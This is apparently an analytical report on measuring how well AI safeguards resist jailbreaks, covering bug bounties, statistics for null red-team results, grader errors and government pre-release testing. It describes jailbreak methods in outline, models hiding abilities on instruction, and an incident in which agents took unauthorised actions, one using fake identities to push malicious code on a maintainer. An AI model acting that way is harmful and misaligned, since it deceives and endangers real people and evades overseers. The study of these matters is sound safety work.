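Suppose a universal jailbreak exists and a company invites 200 people to look for it. In Anthropic's first bounty, 45% of those invited became active, so perhaps 90 people take part. Suppose 2% of them have the skill to find the jailbreak, and each of those has a 30% chance of finding it in the time the prize seems to justify. Each active participant then has a 0.6% chance on average, and the chance that nobody finds the jailbreak is 0.994^90, or 58%.

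If a larger prize leads the skilled people to work long enough to double their chances, the figure falls to 34%. If ten times as many people take part and the same share are skilled, it falls below 1%. If the jailbreak needs several messages and the rules allow only a single prompt, nobody will submit it, however many people take part. If someone finds it but has signed a non-disclosure agreement, the public won't hear about it and can't tell whether the safeguard held.

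The number of people who sign up for a contest is a poor guide to how many are skilled. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest in which players tried to trick chatbots into revealing data or making bad decisions. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks. Almost all of these solved the easiest task, but only 74 solved the hardest, and 73 of those solved at least ten tasks in total. Using registrations to measure the skilled effort on the hardest task would have overestimated it about sevenfold.

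Skilled attackers may also be getting scarcer. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, quotes Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, who believes that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. The best performer in the company's first contest was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots, but attacking agents takes more technical knowledge. Fredrikson's company sells red-teaming, so he has an interest in making it sound difficult, but his explanation fits the fact that experts now need more time.

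Companies rely on bounties when they argue that their systems are safe. Anthropic lists a bounty and its classifiers among the measures it uses to meet its own standard for releasing models that might help with weapons. A bounty that produces few reports can therefore seem to support a release, even though the prize may have been too low or the rules too narrow to attract more reports.

### The dispute over access and secrecy

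*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for narrow scope, high barriers to entry and secrecy. When the post appeared, OpenAI's public safety programme had rewarded only six reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post says the most likely explanation for these low figures is that OpenAI's systems are robust, but it also suggests that too few people may have known about the programme or that OpenAI may have been rejecting valid reports to save money. OpenAI publishes no record of the reports it rejects, so outsiders can't check whether any were valid.

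The post also objects to OpenAI's requirement that a hijacking attack work at least half the time. The objection is strong for agents, because an attack that works 10% of the time would still hijack about 100 of 1,000 agents that read the page carrying it. A lower threshold would give reviewers more work, since they would have to repeat each attack many times to rule out a fluke. But OpenAI could pay for attacks that work 10% of the time and still reject those that worked only once.

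Anthropic says it restricts entry so that it can give participants timely feedback, which is a real constraint when people have to read the reports. The post suggests using language models to grade submissions so that more people can take part, and Anthropic's demo did roughly that. But participants in its first bounty found ways to fool the automated grader, so people would still have to review the best submissions.

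Safety is another reason to screen participants. People who learn from a grader which answers about weapons are detailed enough gain information that a real attacker would struggle to get. Anthropic scored its applicants for ethics as well as skill, although a written application can't reliably identify someone with bad intentions. Letting newcomers prove themselves in a test environment without sensitive information, as the post proposes, would at least reduce the risk, and would admit talented people without a track record.

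The case for keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret is stronger, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness. But this does not justify hiding how many people took part, how long they worked and how many questions the best attempt answered. Anthropic has published such figures for several bounties without releasing the most dangerous prompts. It also chose to disclose the bug that let one participant get passing answers to all ten questions. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover findings and communications as well as prompts, so the public would learn of a similar incident in one of its biology bounties only if OpenAI chose to publish it.

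## What can be inferred when testers find no way through

When testers find no way through a safeguard, it may have no weakness of the kind they sought. The weakness may also be rare, or the testers may have looked in the wrong place. Statistics can put an upper limit on the share of similar attacks that would work, but they provide little information about other kinds of attack.

### The rule of three

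Suppose a share p of all possible attacks would get past a safeguard, and testers try n of them at random. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance that every try fails is (1 − p)^n. If nothing gets through, the testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

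Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect not seen in the trials.

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none worked on as many as 75% of the requests in any area. This puts an upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of combinations that work that well. But the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. If that many worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1,000 working combinations would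 take about 300,000 random tries without a success.

The 300,000 figure is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Many of the combinations would be close variants that a single fix might stop, but an attacker needs only one.

A small test that finds no way through a safeguard can be weaker evidence that it works than a large test that finds one. No successes in 100 tries puts an upper limit of 3% on the attack success rate, whereas one success in 1,000 tries puts the limit at about 0.6%.

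What people knew before the test matters too. The UK institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so it is reasonable to expect one in the next system. Suppose the chance that one exists is 95%, and a red team would find an existing one 60% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that one exists is still

0.95 × 0.4 / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05) = 88%

### Why attack attempts are rarely random draws

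The limit of 300,000 working combinations assumes that each of the 100 million combinations was equally likely to enter the sample. But Timm and colleagues spread their sample evenly over the 23 building blocks that carry the harmful request, with about 43 tries for each. Some blocks may combine with the other techniques in many more ways than others. If one block accounted for half of all combinations, 43 failed tries would leave an upper limit of nearly 7% of that block's combinations, or more than 3 million.

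This limit holds even if many of the combinations are alike, because a random sample from a toolkit still represents the toolkit. Similarity becomes a problem when people write the attacks and the testers want to draw conclusions about other people. One person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together, and correcting for this requires an estimate of how closely they are correlated, which a test with no successes can't provide.

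Medical researchers have faced the same difficulty. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017), in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, reported 10,249 treatments of 2,424 young children with no adverse events related to the varnish. They couldn't estimate the correlation between treatments of the same child, so they calculated the upper limit on the adverse event rate for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. By the rule of three, the limit is about 1 in 3,400 treatments if the treatments are independent, and about 1 in 800 if a child who reacts once would react every time. A red team could report its null results the same way. If 20 people made 50 attempts each and every attempt failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be between 0.3% and about 14%, depending on how correlated each person's attempts were.

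Results also resemble one another because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran the same automated search three times on 100 harmful requests against a small open model with no added safeguards. The correlation between the results of any two runs averaged 0.62. With that correlation, 300 attempts give only about as much information as 134 independent ones.

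A more serious problem is that the next attacker may use a different kind of attack. One safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, stopped all 100 prompts that ended in a particular string of characters. The rule of three therefore gives an upper limit of 3% on the success rate of that kind of attack. The researchers then used a search that builds prompts out of fluent sentences. At the same setting, the filter stopped none of these prompts, and 72% of the attempts got harmful answers.

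### Thirteen jailbreaks against one

Testers often find a few jailbreaks rather than none, and want to know whether a new safeguard is better than the old one. In the bounties that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants found 13 serious jailbreaks (those answering more than five of the eight questions) in 695,000 queries to the oldest system, and one in 198,000 queries to the system that Anthropic put into production, a 3.7-fold drop in the rate per query.

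If jailbreaks turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The exact 95% intervals are then:

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Queries | 95% interval per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals overlap heavily, but overlap doesn't settle whether two rates differ. A more direct test starts from the total of 14 jailbreaks. The production system received 22% of the combined queries, so if the two systems were equally strong, each jailbreak had a 22% chance of being found there. The chance that at most one of the 14 was found there is

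0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

If the two systems were equally strong, a gap at least this favourable to the production system would appear about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of their rates is wide enough that the production system's true rate could be nearly twice the old system's, or less than a hundredth of it.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system is even weaker evidence. Participants found four for the oldest system. If the systems were equally strong, the chance that all four would be found in the oldest system is 0.778^4, or 37%.

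More data would help. If the production system had faced 695,000 queries and participants had found three or four serious jailbreaks, the test would give a value of about 0.01 or 0.02. The three later systems, which all read the question and answer together, had eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries combined. Comparing this combined group with the oldest system gives about 0.045. This is some evidence that the newer design is better, although choosing a grouping after seeing the results makes a low value easier to get.

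These calculations treat queries as independent trials, but a participant may send thousands of queries while developing one idea and may report several versions of it, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The safeguards also protected different models. The oldest system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the production system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have refused some requests that the older model would have answered. In an earlier comparison across two models, Cunningham and colleagues argued that the difference between models mattered little because a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

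The bounty's terms also changed, with less prize money for attacks that got answers to only some of the questions. Someone whose jailbreak got six answers therefore had less reason to report it, although it would have counted as serious. The extra help that participants got in the later rounds should have had the opposite effect. The production system may well be the strongest of the four, but the counts of 13 and one are not enough to establish that.

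### Successes that the grader misses

All these counts depend on graders recognising successful attacks. To check its automated graders, FAR.AI had members of its red team label 600 answers by hand. When the hand label and the automated grade disagreed, reviewers judged the answer again without knowing either verdict. Measured against the final labels, the automated graders had missed 58 of 246 successful attacks (23.6%) and counted 8 of 354 failed attacks as successes.

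Missed successes matter a great deal when a jailbreak must work on 75% of requests to count as universal. At the average error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the graders missed 20 of 60 true successes, so an attack that worked on every biology request would be expected to score only 67%. If the misses were independent, it would have about an 8% chance of reaching the threshold on the full set of 72 requests.

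The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four main models, but these error rates make that weak evidence. The graders' miss rate must vary between attacks, because they did pass ten biology jailbreaks that the expert had built for an older model, Grok 4.3. The estimated share of biology successes that the graders missed is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 23% to 46%.

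The overall miss rate of 23.6% may be too low for the full test. All the true successes in the sample came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For those models, FAR.AI had chosen roughly equal numbers of answers that the graders had passed and failed, and about 28% of the failed answers were really successes. If the graders passed only one answer in five in the full test and made errors at the same rates, they would have missed more than half of the true successes. There is no direct evidence of the miss rate for the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because the reviewers found no true successes among the 200 answers they checked from those two.

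Testers can adjust the rule of three for this error. If the grading process recognises a working attack with probability s, the upper limit after n tries becomes 3/(n × s). For 1,000 tries, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.39% if s is 76.4%, and to nearly 4% if s is 8%, as in the biology example.

Graders sometimes refuse to judge an answer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, this happened with 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly from the more successful attacks. A second grader judged 167 of them to be successes. Counting the refusals as safe would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points per defence, except for one defence that blocked almost everything before it reached the grader. Testers can easily avoid this error by counting refusals separately and reporting the attack success rate both ways, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did.

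Their grader also missed successes when it did give a verdict. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers by hand, most of them chosen because the grader had refused to judge them or had given inconsistent verdicts. The grader recognised 69% of the answers that the researcher counted as successes. It probably does better on ordinary answers, but borderline answers matter when a developer has already blocked the obvious ones.

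### A minimum price for a jailbreak nobody found

FAR.AI reports its results partly as the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For an attacker who needs only one and looks for it in a single area, its estimates range from $102 for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 to $581 for cyberattacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where the random search found none, FAR.AI gives a lower bound of $14,200.

The calculation imagines an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and tries its combinations in random order. The attacker screens each combination on eight requests, as FAR.AI did, and gives any that survive a longer test, of 103 attempts in all, to confirm that they work reliably. The attacker stops at the first one that passes. Leaving aside a correction for near-duplicates, the expected cost is

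price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before a success

If 18 of 1,000 combinations work, the attacker tries about 56 on average before finding one. If none of the 1,000 work, the same calculation gives an infinite average, so Timm and colleagues replace zero with three, the most successes the rule of three allows. The average is then 333 combinations, and $14,200 works out to about $43 per combination.

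The bound depends on how much FAR.AI searched. If it had tried 10,000 random combinations without success, the same method would give a bound of about $142,000 for the same model. The published bound is also identical in all 12 cases where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, although the models' prices differ. It therefore can't show which of these safeguards is strongest.

Timm and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the average cost of finding a jailbreak. They write that, if a jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k", but many attackers would spend less than the average. If 0.3% of combinations worked, 63% of attackers would find one before spending $14,200, and about a tenth would find one for less than $1,500.

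The bound may be too low for a novice, who would first have to build or obtain a similar toolkit, and it is probably too high for a skilled attacker. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's combinations were universal about 26 times as often as the random ones. The expert's 500 combinations also failed on the two strongest models, but 500 failures only limit the share that work to 0.6%. Using that limit would halve the bound to about $7,100. Neither bound applies to attackers who adapt to the model's responses or get a working jailbreak from someone else.

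### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each attack succeeded. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also uses an estimate of how likely each failed attack was to succeed. A language model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a prompt that usually fails may succeed once in 10,000 tries. The researchers estimate each prompt's probability of success, either by repeating the prompt or from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

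The researchers convert each prompt's success probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

In practice, −ln p for the best prompt, where p is the chance that it works on a given try, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries, and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the pattern continues, the best of 10,000 prompts will work about 0.6% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 2% of the time. A developer who had tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no failures.

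Jones and colleagues tested the method on machine-written prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the best of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to get a harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the best prompt would succeed in more than half of its tries.

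This accuracy is useful for a problem that ordinary testing can't address, but the forecasts covered sets at most 1,000 times as large as the test. Going from FAR.AI's 1,000 combinations to the full 100 million would mean extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. The method also requires a measure of how close each prompt came to succeeding. If a classifier blocks a prompt on every try, the success rate is zero and can't be extrapolated, although the classifier's score might work instead.

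The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones and attackers do not adapt. A more skilled attacker breaks both assumptions. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a separate model that screened prompts and answers cut the fluent search's success rate from 74% to 3%. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. A forecast based on the first attack would not have covered the second. A developer could make a new forecast using prompts from its best red-teamers, but people write far fewer prompts than machines, so ten of those prompts might not represent the extreme tail.

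The method works somewhat better for attackers who share a working prompt, because its forecast for the best prompt shows how effective a shared one might be. But its estimate of total risk assumes that every attempt uses a new prompt. If someone posts a prompt that works 2% of the time, anyone who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with real traffic after release, which could reveal that many people have started using a better prompt.

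### From red-team hours to expected harm

Even an accurate forecast of the failure rate doesn't tell a developer how much harm to expect. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues tries to estimate this from the time red-teamers need to get past the safeguards. In their model, the harm that the assistant adds in a year is

a × D × ∫ [p_with(t) − p_without(t)] f(t) dt

where a is the number of people who attempt the harm each year and D is the average damage if one succeeds. The function f(t) describes how long attackers persist, and the two p functions give the chance of success after time t with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant. The red-teamers' evasion times enter the calculation through p_with.

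Suppose 30 novices make an attempt each year, and ten give up after one month, ten after three months and ten after six. Each month of work adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success with an unguarded assistant and 0.2 points without any assistant. The expected number of successes is then 2.0 a year with the unguarded assistant and 0.2 without any assistant. Suppose also that red-teamers need two days of evasion for every day of requests. The work then takes three times as long, so the expected number of successes with the safeguarded assistant is 0.67 a year. The safeguarded assistant adds 0.47 successes a year, compared with 1.8 for the unguarded one, and passes if the developer's threshold is 0.5.

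A null result is hard to use here because it gives no evasion time to put into the model, but a version of the rule of three can supply a lower limit. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production system without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour of work had the same chance of success, the rule would put the average time needed to find one at 1,736/3 hours or more, a minimum of about 580 hours.

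An average of 580 hours is more than three months of full-time work, but some people would succeed much sooner. At that rate, a person who worked for 80 hours would have a 13% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and about four of 30 such people would succeed. The calculation also assumes that every hour of work is equally likely to succeed, which is doubtful. Most participants may have had almost no chance, while a few experts might need far fewer than 580 hours.

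The safety case covers only novices, who should be less skilled than the red team. It also needs experts to confirm separately that the assistant could not raise the risk above the threshold in any other way. The case can fail if the attackers are better at evasion than the red team. In the example, if they need only half a day of evasion for each day's worth of requests, the assistant adds 1.13 successes a year, more than twice the threshold. Experts have broken a safeguard that survived a bounty, so a developer should treat the evasion time as uncertain and check how low it could go before the system fails the test.

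The model assumes that each attempt is independent, which is no longer true when attackers share jailbreaks. Once a universal jailbreak is public, evasion takes almost no time for anyone, and the added harm in the example returns to 1.8 successes a year. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case. Attackers start at random times, and the safeguards stop working on a chosen day. Everyone in the middle of an attempt keeps their progress and continues as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant.

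With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold, because attackers still needed time to finish the rest of the work. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month of identifying it, so the risk stays acceptable. The three months result from the chosen settings and are not a finding about any real system. The simulation also assumes that the leak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic for a publicized jailbreak.

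The developer also has to notice the jailbreak in time. The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's one month begins only when an evaluation detects the danger. A jailbreak that circulates privately for more than two months could therefore push the risk over the threshold even if the developer meets its one-month deadline. The deadline also would not help with harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

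## Testing by government institutes before release

To estimate how much harm an AI system could add, testers must measure how long attackers need to evade its safeguards and how much the model would then help them. Few outsiders can measure the second, because developers rarely let anyone use a powerful model without its safeguards. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are an exception. Both test models before release, and developers sometimes give them versions with safeguards switched off.

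### What the institutes receive

The British government set up AISI in 2023. AISI had studied more than 30 leading AI systems by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Companies take part by choice, so they can decide which models to submit, how early, and how much access to give. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), for example, describes the company's agreements as voluntary.

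Government testers can get much more access than an ordinary account provides. OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" models, which do not refuse harmful requests, for its tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and acts for its user. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for safety. Seeing this reasoning makes it easier to work out why an attack failed and what to change.

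CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but did not provide for informing the public about the tests. CAISI has since renegotiated both. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the current versions as memoranda of understanding, which usually don't bind the parties as a contract would.

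On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The government technology site MeriTalk reports that CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That count does not separate tests of safeguards from tests of capability, and it does not measure how well any safeguards performed.

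Both institutes limit what they publish. AISI's trends report leaves out the names of the models in its main safeguard comparisons and the details of high-risk tasks. CAISI used to publish reports on some of the models it tested, but in June 2026 Trump administration officials told it to pause publication while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

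### Testing with the safeguards on and off

AISI tests safeguards by having its staff pose as attackers and try to get forbidden answers from a protected system. It also tests the most a model can do. Safeguards interfere with this, so AISI has had developers' classifiers switched off for its cyber tests. In biology, it has compared beginners who used leading models with beginners who had only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

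Tests of safeguards and tests of capabilities can both make a system look safer than it is if the testers aren't skilled enough. A weak red team misses jailbreaks, and testers who can't get a model to perform at its best underestimate what it can do. AISI spent two weeks improving the prompts and tools it gave one model for cyber tasks. The model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text it had needed before.

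A model could also do badly on these tests on purpose. AISI found that some models can hide their abilities when told to, but by late 2025 it had not seen one do this without being told to.

Testing with safeguards disabled can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with the developers' cyber classifiers off and internet access on. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

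AISI is now tightening network controls and adding live monitoring. OpenAI said it would review how it handles testers' requests for lowered safeguards and internet access. Stricter terms should make the tests safer, but if companies become reluctant to switch safeguards off, the institutes will be less able to measure what a model can do.

### What AISI found when it attacked safeguards

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, using a fairly demanding standard. The jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information that was almost as accurate as what a similar model would give without safeguards.

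How far this result generalises depends on how many systems the red team attacked. AISI's research covered about 30 systems, but it may not have tested the safeguards of all of them. If it did, and future systems resemble those 30, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 10% on the share of future systems that would withstand the same team. If it tested only ten, the limit is about 26%.

For each of two systems, AISI recorded how long an expert took to find a universal attack that made the model comply with a high proportion of harmful biology requests. The earlier system took 10 minutes and the later one more than seven hours, which AISI describes as a 40-fold difference in effort. A weakness that was already public was enough to break the earlier system, but the later one required a new jailbreak.

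The ratio partly measures whether the developer had blocked a known attack. If the earlier system's developer had blocked that attack, the expert would have had to find another, and nobody knows how long that would have taken. Blocking public attacks is still very important against novices, who are the least able to invent their own. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its expert did to develop an attack like the one on the later system.

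Two timings are also very little data. Suppose both systems were equally hard to break and the expert had the same chance of success in every minute of work. The chance that the second system would take at least 42 times as long as the first is

1 / (1 + 42) ≈ 2%

So luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the true ratio of average times runs from about 1.1 to more than 1,600. AISI may also have chosen this pair because the contrast was large. It warns in its report that progress can seem rapid or very limited depending on the systems and kinds of misuse measured.

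The 40-fold comparison measures compliance, and AISI cautions that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use. But a seven-hour requirement would do little to stop someone who can hire an expert. At $150 an hour, that time would cost about $1,050, a small part of the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues set for the novice in their safety case.

Biology is among the best-defended areas, and progress elsewhere has been slower. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Models whose weights are public are especially hard to protect, because anyone can remove their refusal training and switch off the classifiers around them with little effort, and the developer can't fix copies that other people are running.

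More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attacks from Gray Swan's agent competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it.

AISI's experts continued to find weaknesses in 2026, including the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. GPT-5.5 is from a much newer generation than the models in the trends report, and its developer had worked with AISI for some time, so long cooperation evidently doesn't guarantee that a new model will withstand the institute's attacks.

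### Faults that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The researchers then combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI released fixes within one business day.

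The case is good evidence that outsiders can see the importance of a flaw that a developer has dismissed. But it concerns protecting users from attackers, so it provides little evidence about safeguards that stop users from getting dangerous help.

AISI's work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent is more relevant to misuse. Its experts attacked the biology safeguards over several rounds and reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI changed the products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers. The number of vulnerabilities is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each one was and whether they were separate weaknesses or small variants of one jailbreak.

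NIST credits CAISI's work with AISI for concrete security improvements at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

According to AISI, these engagements are meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers strengthen their systems. These two purposes can conflict, because an institute whose attacks have shaped a safeguard is no longer a fresh red team for the next version.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

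On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a new way to review powerful models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

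The agencies must first develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building would be covered. If it would, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

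The review period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The government could therefore finish its review before the developer has settled on the safeguards for public release.

Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. The legal analysis site Just Security notes that the order cites no statute that could support such a requirement, and argues that the courts would quickly block one imposed without statutory authority.

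The benchmark measures cyber capability, not safeguards. A high score means the model could be very useful to a hacker who got its full help, but it doesn't show how hard that help is to get from the product people will use. AISI's comparison suggests that a model's resistance to attack can't be inferred from its capability, since capability explained so little of the variation in resistance between models. The benchmark also doesn't cover biological and chemical weapons, the subjects of most of the safeguard tests by Anthropic and OpenAI.

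Officials could also use their access period to attack the safeguards, which section 3 neither prohibits nor requires. They can't do this if the model they receive has had its safeguards removed.

### A framework the public cannot read

The US government had finalized its voluntary AI safety tests by August 3. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the tests measure AI models' hacking ability. The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that several things remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

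The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A columnist at the news site Semafor accepts that secret tests do not inspire confidence but argues that the government has little to hide yet, because testing of advanced AI is still so immature. That may be right, but it would be a reason to publish the framework, since outside experts could then help improve it.

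Keeping the test items classified is reasonable. But the public also doesn't know the threshold, how the tests are scored, or what happens to a model that exceeds the threshold, so outsiders learn very little from hearing that a model has been through the process.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different concern, that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess, but they depend on government contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agencies whose standard they were checking. Still, a second group with security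 clearance could rerun the benchmark and find simple mistakes.

### Pressure behind a voluntary system

American developers have had strong reasons to cooperate since June 12, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, removing them from public access. The government restored access only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

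Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, and about two weeks later the administration agreed to a broad release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The centre is a liberal think tank that often criticises the administration, and Conner also wrote this article, so the two pieces are not independent. A White House official denied the licensing claim, telling CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

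As the official's account implies, the order itself creates no licence. But export controls are a separate power, and a company that has just seen a competitor lose access to its market will think carefully before refusing a request. This pressure probably makes testers more likely to get the models they ask for. It also means that a release may depend on the company's relationship with the administration, and without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a delay reflects a bad test result or a political dispute.

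### Whether Britain may test American models early

AISI depends on American companies for most of the models it wants to test, so US government decisions can affect its access. On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes the story to one person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

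On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' questions about that report.

Under the original request, AISI had to wait for an American review, according to Politico, while the Telegraph reported that it could not have the models before release at all. A short wait would take away some of AISI's testing time, but a ban would leave it testing products that people were already using. It isn't clear whether the reversal ended the American claim to review models first or only shortened the wait. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still considered it an open question whether the unpublished framework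 prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

A rule that one government tests first could help if the testers shared their results, because the second team could then concentrate on what the first had missed. Otherwise, the second team may spend much of a shorter testing period finding the same jailbreaks again.
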